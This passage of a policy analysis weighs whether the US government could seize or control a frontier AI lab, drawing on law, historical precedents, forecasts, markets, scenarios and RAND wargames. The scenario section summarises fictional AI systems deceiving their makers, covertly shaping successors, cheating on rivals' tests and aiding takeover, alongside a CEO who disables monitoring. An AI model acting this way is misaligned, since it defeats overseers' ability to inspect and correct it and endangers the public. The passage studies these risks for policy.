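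The Atomic Energy Act is far stricter. It makes information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel secret as soon as anyone works it out, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government can ask a court to block its publication, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

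A model that could explain how to build a nuclear weapon might contain information covered by the Atomic Energy Act, and the government could then restrict who had access to the model. The Act would not cover the model's skill at hacking or AI research. Ordinary classification would not cover those skills either, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress would have to pass a new law to make some AI research secret from its creation.

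### What the Constitution forbids

A president who found no suitable statute might claim that the office itself gives them the power to act. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a steel strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, and the owners sued. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

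Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in a separate opinion in that case. A president has the most power when acting with the approval of Congress. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and can prevail in court only if the Constitution gives the president alone authority over the matter.

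Much would depend on how a judge read the Defense Production Act. Government lawyers would cite its broad language on contracts and allocation to show that Congress had approved the order. The company's lawyers would reply that Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property and let it expire in 1953, so taking a model now would go against what Congress decided. But Congress may let a power expire without meaning to forbid everything similar.

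One seizure law from Truman's time survives in the military draft statute. It lets the president take possession of a factory that refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. Truman's lawyers admitted in 1952 that they had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes then in force. A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would face a similar problem, because Congress has not authorized any purchase of the lab's secret model.

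The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and a company's secret model weights probably qualify. Courts generally refuse to block a taking if the government has authority for it and the owner can sue for compensation, so the company would lose its model immediately and then spend years in court over the amount. A judge would also struggle to value an asset that might let its owner overpower every rival.

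The First Amendment helps a company most when the government tries to change what a model expresses or to punish the company for criticism. Rozenshtein considers it an open question whether training choices count as protected editorial decisions, as some of social media companies' choices about their feeds do. A ban on publishing weights could also raise a free speech claim. A lab that wanted to keep its model secret from the government would have a much weaker claim, because giving officials a file in private does not force anyone to express an opinion.

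### An order for the weights of an unreleased model

Suppose the president orders a company to hand over the weights of a model that it uses only internally. The table gives the likely outcome under each legal instrument. It also shows whether the instrument could stop the company from using the model, because a company that gives the government a copy of the weights can keep using its own.

| Instrument | Could it deliver the weights? | Could it stop internal use? |
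|---|---|---|
| Title I | Doubtful; the company sells access, not weights | Perhaps, by taking up its computing power |
| Title III | Only if the company accepts an offer | No |
| Title VII | Reports and inspection, probably not a working copy | No |
| Export-control letter | No | For foreign staff only |
| IEEPA | Very unlikely | Only through a foreign interest |
| Supply-chain designation | No | No |
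| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Only for nuclear weapons information |
| Presidential power alone | Probably not, after *Youngstown* | Probably not |

The main dispute would be over Title I. The government would argue that the Act lets the president impose a contract on anyone "capable" of performing it, and that the company is capable because the weights already exist and only need to be copied. The company would answer that the order is for an item it does not supply, since it has never sold weights and does not offer this model in any form. Commerce could override the regulation that allows such a refusal, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act itself authorizes the order. The company has the better argument if the order covers every copy, because that would in effect be requisition. The government would have a stronger case for a narrower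 order to let officials run the model on the company's own computers, since this resembles a service that labs already sell.

Officials could try to get around the limits on Title I by using Title VII to demand a model's weights, arguing that weights are just numbers and therefore information. But Congress gave the president the power to demand information in order to carry out the rest of the Act, and a judge who let the government subpoena a working copy of the model would make the limits on Title I nearly pointless. A demand for test results or a supervised inspection of the model would probably stand.

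An official who mainly wanted to slow the lab down might do better to target its computing power than its weights. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so a priority order for a large block of it would be for an existing product, where the government's legal position is most secure. The provider would have to serve the government first, even if this displaced the lab, and the Act protects suppliers from damages when they break other contracts to comply. The government would need a real defense use for the chips, and a judge might object if the use were only a pretext. No government has tried this against an AI lab, but a company could lose a lead of a few months before a court settled the matter.

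We can't infer from the law whether a government would wait for the courts. Courts can be fast. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first sued. But Truman seized the steel mills before any judge had ruled and held them for 55 days. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its models on the day the letter arrived, and the restrictions eased through negotiation, without a court ruling. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. Rozenshtein similarly argued that the defense secretary did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

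Winning in court later would also be worth less to a lab than it was to the steel companies. Truman returned the mills intact on the day of the ruling. A judge can order officials to delete their copy of a model, but cannot restore the months the company lost or make the officials forget what they learned from it. No one can tell from the law whether a president who believed that one model would decide the balance of world power would obey such a ruling.

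## Historical precedents and expert forecasts

The US government has led the development of some important technologies and left others to private companies. That record gives a rough starting estimate of what it would do about AI. The most systematic attempt to use it is *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They collected 35 US innovations and checked whether the government had led each one. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also received the finished product.

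### Base rates from 35 innovations

Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted the innovations into five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that share some feature with advanced AI.

| Reference class | Share led by the government | Feature shared with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard to build and the payoff is uncertain |
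| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| Megaprojects | 78% | It may cost a vast amount of money |
| Past AI systems | 23% | It continues the same line of research |

The dataset counts a project as a megaproject if it cost more than 0.1% of GDP while it lasted. Its past AI systems are American models with over 1,000 citations that the research group Epoch AI considers historically significant. It leaves out anything developed abroad or jointly with other countries, such as the steam engine, antibiotics and the Human Genome Project.

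Anderson-Samways and Delaney also built a tool that combines the classes into one estimate. It uses a linear regression to work out how strongly each feature goes along with government leadership, then predicts the outcome for an AI system that has all five features. Users can give more weight to the classes they find relevant. With equal weights, the tool puts the probability of a government-led project at 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. (A plain average of the five shares would be about 52%. The regression gives a different answer because it combines the features' separate effects.)

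The estimate depends more on the choice of reference class than on the arithmetic. Someone who sees AI as another megaproject would start near 78%, while someone who expects future AI systems to come from the same sources as past ones would start at 23%. Neither choice is obviously right. Governments tend to lead megaprojects because nobody else can pay for them, but private investors are already paying for AI. Researchers built many past AI systems when the field had little military value, so the government had less reason to take charge. Each class also has so few cases that reclassifying one project could move its share by several percentage points.

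A larger problem is that the dataset records who built a technology first. A company near decisive strategic advantage would already have built the technology, or nearly built it, and the government would have to intervene partway through. As one participant in the workshop described below noted, the dataset contains no nationalizations. Individual cases in which a state confronted a technology in private hands are more informative about such interventions, though there are few good ones.

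### The bomb, the railways, radio and cryptography

The atomic bomb is the precedent people in AI cite most, but no company was close to building one. The US Army ran the project from 1942 and hired companies to do much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

Some of the uranium the army needed was already in private hands. Edgar Sengier, who ran a Belgian mining company, shipped more than 1,000 tons of rich uranium ore to a warehouse on Staten Island in 1940. He tried to sell it and told the State Department about it in early 1942, but the department showed little interest for months. In September, an army officer visited him and agreed to buy the ore at their first meeting. The government moved very quickly once the right official knew what to ask for.

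The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any wartime measure. It created a civilian commission that owned the country's supply of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it, and it abolished patents on nuclear weapons. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954 or nuclear fuel until 1964. A Congress that feared superintelligence could pass a similar law covering large computing clusters. But Congress passed the 1946 act a year after the world had seen what the bomb could do, and the government had paid for most of the plants the act covered. If Congress waited for an equally public demonstration from an AI company, the company might already have gained a decisive advantage.

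The railways are a better example of the state taking over a working private industry. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railway companies tried to coordinate their traffic through a voluntary board, but by winter loaded freight cars were jamming the lines to the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December under a 1916 law that allowed him to take over transport in wartime. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as a single network. The owners kept their shares and received rent based on their earlier income, and the government returned the lines in March 1920.

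Wilson's 1917 takeover of the railroads gave the government control of a huge industry without ownership. It shows that a president can impose such control in days if Congress has already granted the power, which Harry Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Even so, Wilson waited almost nine months, in the middle of a war, while voluntary coordination failed to fix an obvious problem. Officials also didn't depend on a small group of irreplaceable people. Most railway staff kept doing their usual jobs, and William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, raised their pay. Researchers at an AI lab would find it much easier to leave.

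The early history of radio shows how much a government can get from a company by asking. The US Navy ran most American wireless stations during the First World War and wanted to keep them, but Congress would not agree. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that such demands for state control eventually come with every major revolution in information technology. In 1919 General Electric told the navy that it was about to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company, and naval officers asked it not to. General Electric dropped the sale, bought Marconi's American subsidiary and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20% of the shares, and an admiral attended its board meetings.

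An AI lab might accept a similar bargain, in which the government keeps the technology out of foreign hands and the company gets a protected position at home. The navy reached its bargain in only a few months, without a new law. But it learned of the sale from General Electric itself, which gained a great deal by cooperating.

The US government tried for about two decades to control cryptography, which, like AI, consisted mostly of ideas and software. In the early 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) employed most of the country's cryptographers. When IBM designed a cipher for commercial use, the NSA persuaded the company to accept a shorter key, which led critics to suspect that the agency wanted to be able to break the cipher. IBM also knew of a powerful attack and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret until outside researchers rediscovered it around 1990. IBM, a large company with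 government customers, was willing to cooperate, and the public knew little about its cooperation.

University researchers were harder to manage. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee warned their professional society that papers on cryptography might violate arms-export law, but Hellman's group presented its work anyway. In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act, then withdrew both within months after protests. The NSA eventually settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

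The government tried to influence the commercial encryption market with the Clipper chip. AT&T was preparing to sell a telephone that encrypted calls, and the Clinton administration feared that the police would no longer be able to listen in. In 1993 it proposed a chip designed by the NSA, with two government agencies holding a copy of each chip's key. AT&T agreed to use it, but hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access, and the government dropped the plan within a few years. Export controls were more effective. They led American companies to sell software with deliberately weakened encryption abroad until the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

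Frontier AI should be easier for governments to contain than cryptography was, because anyone with a computer could write encryption software, while training a frontier model takes huge data centers that officials can easily find. However, the NSA understood codes better than the companies did, and the government has no comparable lead in AI. The government could also accept losing the fight over encryption, because strong encryption made surveillance harder but didn't give anyone the power to overthrow the state.

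No owner in these cases hid the technology from the government to use it first. The government imposed its strictest controls during a world war or just after one, and otherwise it mostly bargained. A secret project in peacetime would be new, and officials would have to recognize it as an emergency before the wartime examples became relevant.

### What 11 forecasters and experts predicted

Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a three-hour online workshop to get estimates from people who could weigh such differences. They invited 26 people and 11 came. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy who had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the government-facing divisions of AI companies.

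The workshop used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant first made an estimate alone and wrote down the reasons. They then read one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at the data on the 35 innovations, and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator. Finally, they revised their estimates, and the organizers averaged them. The method doesn't require the group to agree, because forcing a consensus on such a hard question would make the result look more certain than it was.

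The forecast concerned the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which the report calls AIR-10. The speedup covers work on algorithms and new model designs, but not better chips or the engineering of large training runs. In an ideal test, organizers would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035.

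On average, participants gave a 34% probability that a government-led project would build it, well below the 59% from the regression. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant chose a range that would probably contain the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information, so its width reflects how much they thought they might be missing. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The experts' average might be higher because they knew more about how Washington works, but with groups of five and six, one or two unusual answers could account for much of the gap.

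They also divided the 34% among five forms that such a project could take.

| Form of project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies might prefer a contract to later coercion | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
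| Government lab from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might make a sudden advance | Companies already want to build the system |

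The two coercive forms, nationalization and legal compulsion, make up only 7 of the 34 points. Most of the rest involves companies that join willingly, as DuPont did, or at least sign a contract. If a government-led project built the system, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would run it. The corresponding figure in the historical data was 77%, but the organizers calculated it only after the workshop.

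Three participants cited national security as a reason to expect a government-led project, especially if China were close to catching up. Four thought the government would instead prefer to support private companies, partly because it lacks expertise of its own. Four also thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. One doubted that officials would notice the threshold: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

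Another participant thought the government was probably well aware of progress inside American companies and would not be surprised. These two participants disagreed about the fact that matters most for a lab-led exit, and they could not settle it at the workshop. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and the first answers still predicted the final ones very closely. The average interval widened slightly.

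The other 66% includes cases in which the government could still constrain the company. A project would count as private even if the president received daily reports on a training run and could stop it but let it continue, or if the law made the company give the government a copy of the finished model. Either arrangement could end a lab's plan. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it. A tenfold speedup in research is also not yet a decisive strategic advantage, so officials who missed the speedup might still have time to act before a lab gained that advantage.

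The 34% is therefore better evidence of who will build advanced AI than of who will control it. The participants' reasons are more useful than their numbers for judging how a government would likely respond to a company that is already ahead. Several expected the government to intervene late and take what had already been built.

### Prediction markets and the events since 2025

Online forecasting platforms host more direct questions about whether the government will take control. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any US AI company or project before 2029. Kalshi, where traders bet real money, has a similar question about "operational control" before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* and Octagon AI report its prices. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will any of the below AI companies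 be nationalized* distinguishes "soft" from "hard" nationalization.

| Platform and question | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: control of a company or project before 2029 | Late 2025 | 20% |
| Metaculus: same question | June 2026 | 23% |
| Kalshi: operational control before 2030 | March 2026 | 37% |
| Kalshi: same question | April 2026 | 40% |
| Manifold: "hard" nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | September 2025 | 47% |
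| Manifold: "soft" nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | September 2025 | 78% |

Kalshi's later deadline explains some of the difference from Metaculus, and the vague word "control" may explain more. The Manifold figures deserve little weight because very few people had traded. Kalshi's price is also unsteady, and jumped nine percentage points on 18 April 2026. Still, forecasts on the two better-established platforms put the chance of a takeover before the end of the decade between 20% and 40%. Forecasters on an older Metaculus question, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite, gave only a 13% chance that a government project would be the first to develop "transformative AI". The two forecasts are compatible if forecasters expect the state to take over what companies have built.

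Bets on government ownership moved much more. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that in June 2026 the odds of a US stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose by 46 points to 64%. President Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive had all backed some form of public stake in AI companies. But the odds of a stake are little evidence of whether the government could stop the managers.

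Since the workshop, the government has used its power over companies in ways that the 2025 questions barely covered. It has bought stakes in several technology companies, including Intel, IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to Fortune. Workshop participants had imagined officials legally compelling a company to build something. Officials instead used a supply-chain designation to punish Anthropic for its contract terms, and the June 2026 export-control letter to cut off access to existing models. None of this would count as a government-led project under the workshop's definition.

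The designation did not alarm traders much. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a market on Anthropic's expected value at its initial public offering. The estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two, partly because the company seemed likely to win on appeal. The traders made a sensible bet about Anthropic's business, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose model could overpower the state, since the government would then have far more reason to persist.

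Politics has also changed. Three workshop participants thought public opinion and lobbying ruled out nationalization. By October 2026, Ackerman (2026) was arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the companies into national labs if they fail financially. The workshop had not considered this route, which would apply more readily to a lab in financial trouble than to one pulling ahead. These are commentators' views, and the White House has moved the other way. On 29 September it endorsed a "morally binding" pledge. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the companies' own boards handle audits under the pledge, and no public authority can impose sanctions.

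The workshop's warning about speed has held up better than its view of politics, given the acceleration Amodei described in September 2026. If the tenfold system arrives soon, a private company will almost certainly build it, because a consortium or a government lab would take time to set up.

A November 2026 forecast comes closest to addressing whether a company could succeed alone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of that risk involves a head of government, for example one who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act alone come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful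 and has the means to stop it.

These numbers are partly gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges, and they cover only a permanent seizure of power. A company that used its lead only to win time or regulation might meet less resistance. The reasoning behind the low figure also assumes that the government would notice in time, which several of the workshop's participants doubted.

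## Published scenarios of governments and labs

Some forecasters have written stories that include what a probability leaves out, such as who tells officials about a new model, what the officials do with the news, and how many weeks they take to act. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Its lead author is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and the Chinese DeepCent. It splits into two endings in October 2027.

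### From a secret model to an oversight committee

The table shows OpenBrain's progress alongside what the governments know and do. The speedups are for research on algorithms, compared with the same research without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | What the governments know and do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 speeds up research by 50% | China begins to nationalize its AI research |
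| Late 2026 | A cheap version of Agent-1 goes on sale | The US Defense Department quietly starts hiring OpenBrain |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of research but stays inside the company | A few dozen US officials know what it can do, and so do Chinese spies |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 hacks almost as well as the best people | The president adds security terms to OpenBrain's contract, and China steals the weights |
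| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than any person | No new measure |
| May 2027 | Agent-3 is still secret | The president has seen an early version, and staff must get security clearances |
| August 2027 | AI speeds up research 25-fold | The White House plans for using the Defense Production Act and for bombing Chinese data centers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 speeds up research 50-fold and seems to be deceiving its makers | No new measure |
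| October 2027 | An employee leaks a warning about Agent-4 | A joint Oversight Committee starts making the main decisions |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer model (slowdown ending) | The president merges most large US computing clusters under OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence exists (race ending) | People probably have their last chance to keep control |

In AI 2027, the US government usually learns of OpenBrain's advances fairly soon but gains control late. OpenBrain shows officials its models because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop it, and might find out anyway. In February 2027 a cabinet discussion touches on nationalization, but the president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, warn him that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Officials get a share in managing the company eight months later. Woodrow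 Wilson took about as long to seize the railways in 1917, but by September 2027 OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a month of deliberation spans about four years of such progress.

The government first gains a presence inside OpenBrain after the theft of Agent-2. Someone with an administrator's credentials lets the attackers into 25 servers, and each server sends out a different 4% of the file, all in under two hours. A monitoring AI notices the odd traffic, and the company tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Clearance rules later push out some foreigners, as well as people who worry about AI safety, because officials fear they might talk to the press. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. The theft is one of the story's better-supported steps.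 In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major labs had told him China has probably penetrated the labs already.

In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its AI work much earlier than the United States does because it is behind, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its companies first share information, and over the following year their best researchers join a single group led by DeepCent. The government builds a huge, closely guarded data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new chips. This security limits the damage from American cyberattacks, launched in retaliation for China's theft of an OpenBrain model. Even so, in August 2027 DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain and has half its computing power, and American diplomats ignore Chinese hints about an arms control treaty.

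When the warning about Agent-4 reaches the *New York Times*, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and officials. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone.

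In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and so loses its lead over DeepCent. The president compensates by using the Defense Production Act to close the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this works only because the rival companies' leaders agree to it. The leaders accept token payments, file no lawsuits and get seats on the committee. The Act contains no power to take over a company, so a single leader who refused could challenge the merger in court.

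The slowdown resembles the pause in a lab-led exit, but OpenBrain could not have sustained it alone, because it used up its lead within weeks and needed the state to restore that lead. OpenBrain never tries to defy the government, so we can't tell from the scenario whether a company could. The president leaves the lab in private hands because he sees it as his best means of beating China, and he tightens control when he begins to doubt that the lab's aims match the country's.

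### A chief executive who misleads officials

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) keeps the same company and dates but gives OpenBrain a chief executive who wants to rule. The story begins in July 2027, when he concludes that the government will soon push him aside. He briefs officials every week and argues against more oversight by pointing to the race with China. Meanwhile, he plans with a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs.

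In August he pretends to be running a secret investigation into spies, and a few obedient employees give him the access he lacks. With some monitoring switched off, copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's models on doctored data. Agent-4 then appears to follow the company's rules but actually serves him.

The president still creates an Oversight Committee later that year, and it takes away the chief executive's special access. This makes no difference, because the AI that the committee relies on already works for him. In early 2028 the AI lobbies for a merger of American computing power, and the president again uses the Defense Production Act to carry it out. Leaders of rival companies suspect a trick and get permission to test the model, but it can cheat on their tests. The committee and the merger, which averted disaster in the slowdown ending, here remove the plotter's last competitors.

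Kastner's key assumption is that nobody outside the chief executive's control can check whom the AI serves. The scenario also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, which many safety researchers doubt. The two assumptions are hard to reconcile, since a chief executive who can't inspect the model's goals can't be sure it is loyal to him either. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent the plot by monitoring everyone at the company, including its leaders, before models can hide their goals. If making AI safe required a government-led slowdown, officials would probably be watching closely enough to make the plot harder.

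The team at the AI Futures Project guesses that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over. That is high enough to take the scenario seriously. In the scenario, the chief executive has to hide his plan from the state for only about two months, because the AI does nearly all the work. Only a few employees need to help, and they don't know why.

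### Governments that act earlier, or not at all

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China act early and agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040.

Under the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace 98.5% of the existing ones, and move those to data centers that each side can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models there, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The companies remain private but lose the freedom to pull ahead in secret, which a lab-led exit requires.

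The scenario depends on an American government that makes only good choices. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Other countries are meant to behave as they realistically would, and the group argues that China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

One reader objected in the comments that the scenario never considers a government takeover of the companies. In the scenario's 2028 election, candidates compete to offer dramatic answers to AI, and taking over unpopular companies would be the simplest promise to make. The reader is too confident that the Defense Production Act would allow a takeover, but a new Congress could pass a law allowing one.

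Even the milder arrangement would require heavy coercion if it included full openness about research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up their trade secrets. Its author expects a more limited system of outside audits. Openness would make Kastner's plot much harder, since outsiders could see how the company had trained its models.

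The state has no reason to intervene if AI stalls. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, businesses take years to adopt AI and investors stop paying for ever-larger training facilities. No lab gets near a decisive advantage, so the state doesn't take over the labs on security grounds. This scenario has become less plausible, since investors kept paying and AI progress accelerated in 2026.

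### The story and the record up to December 2026

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that governments would get involved once models could hack. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, argues in Astral Codex Ten that it foresaw "something like the fight over Fable", the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model. He is judging his own team's work, but he can cite an April 2025 post that predicted hacking would frighten officials before bioweapons did, and that the government would step in without fully nationalizing the companies.

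AI 2027 was less accurate about how the government and the labs would get along. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly becomes a customer in 2026, and the White House doesn't order OpenBrain to change anything until August 2027. By February 2026, the real department was threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which the scenario's president plans to use to help the leading lab against its rivals. The export-control letter followed in June, 14 months before the first comparable order in the scenario.

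Washington therefore used coercion sooner than the scenario predicted, but over products and contracts. By early December 2026, it had not taken a seat in any lab's management. In the scenario, a leak about an unreleased model leads to the Oversight Committee, but the government formed no such committee after real employees took similar fears to reporters.

The real race is also closer than the one in the story, where OpenBrain's lead makes it the obvious company to build a national project around. A president who wanted to merge the real leaders' computing power would have to choose a winner or force equals to cooperate. China's merger is harder to judge. Alibaba and DeepSeek were still separate companies in July 2026, but the merger isn't complete in the story until about mid-2027.

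### Coherent is not the same as likely

Anyone writing a full scenario has to say who acts next and why. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny", and told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail under it. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly sets out five futures so that policymakers can test their assumptions.

*AI 2027* passes this test fairly well. Each step gives the next person a reason to act, and the scenario draws on consultations with over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. It also makes clear that the outcome depends on whether the company briefs the president, whether somebody leaks the memo, and how the committee votes. If two committee members change their votes, the race ending becomes the slowdown ending.

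None of this makes the sequence probable. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely to follow from the one before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, even though it makes the story easier to believe. Having two endings also doesn't imply that they are equally likely. According to its foreword, *AI 2027* was first completed with the race ending, and the more hopeful branch was written afterward from roughly the same premises.

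How far government action lags behind AI capability depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which is uncertain. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A government that needed eight months to get from its first discussion of nationalization to a joint committee would have years to spare if the transition took five years, but would be about half a year too late if it took ten weeks.

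*AI 2027* cannot show how real officials would vote. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, quotes his answer: "I don't know. That's a good question." Vance worried that China would not pause, and the same argument wins the vote in the scenario's race ending.

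## Wargames with officials and experts

Wargames make up for part of this weakness, because the people making the decisions did not write the story. An organizer presents a crisis, and the players, some of whom have held senior government jobs, say what they would do. Several groups have run such exercises about advanced AI since about 2020. The organizers still choose the crisis and control what the players know, so the results are better evidence of how officials would reason than of what would happen.

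### How an exercise works

The best-documented series is "Day After AGI", run by RAND, a US research organization that does much of its work for the government. The method is much older. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version about information warfare during a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in five months. Earlier versions dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons.

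*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI exercises, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In many runs they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the meeting. The players represent the interests of their office in the game but don't have to imitate any real official.

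Each exercise has two turns. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options from their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the scenario jumps ahead, usually to a worse situation, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first answers. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that politics and technology otherwise stay much as they are.

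RAND does not score the exercises. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts review the notes for the questions on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had written. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, according to Girven, who described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's published findings therefore cover what the players argued about, but not how many groups would have taken over a lab or how many weeks it would have taken them.

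### A company that asks for help

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to the case of a private lab nearing decisive strategic advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company announces that its AI has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

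The players had to decide how much to believe these claims. The Chinese timetable implied that AGI was achievable within a year, and the company said it had already achieved it. Players wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage, and what that advantage would be. A technical test of the model would answer only part of this, because officials could confirm that an AI matched people at most mental work and still not know whether its owner could stop everyone else from catching up.

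The players also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. Someone who pictures AGI as a very good office worker can wait for the usual reviews, but someone who expects it to soon build a much better system may think that even a few weeks matter.

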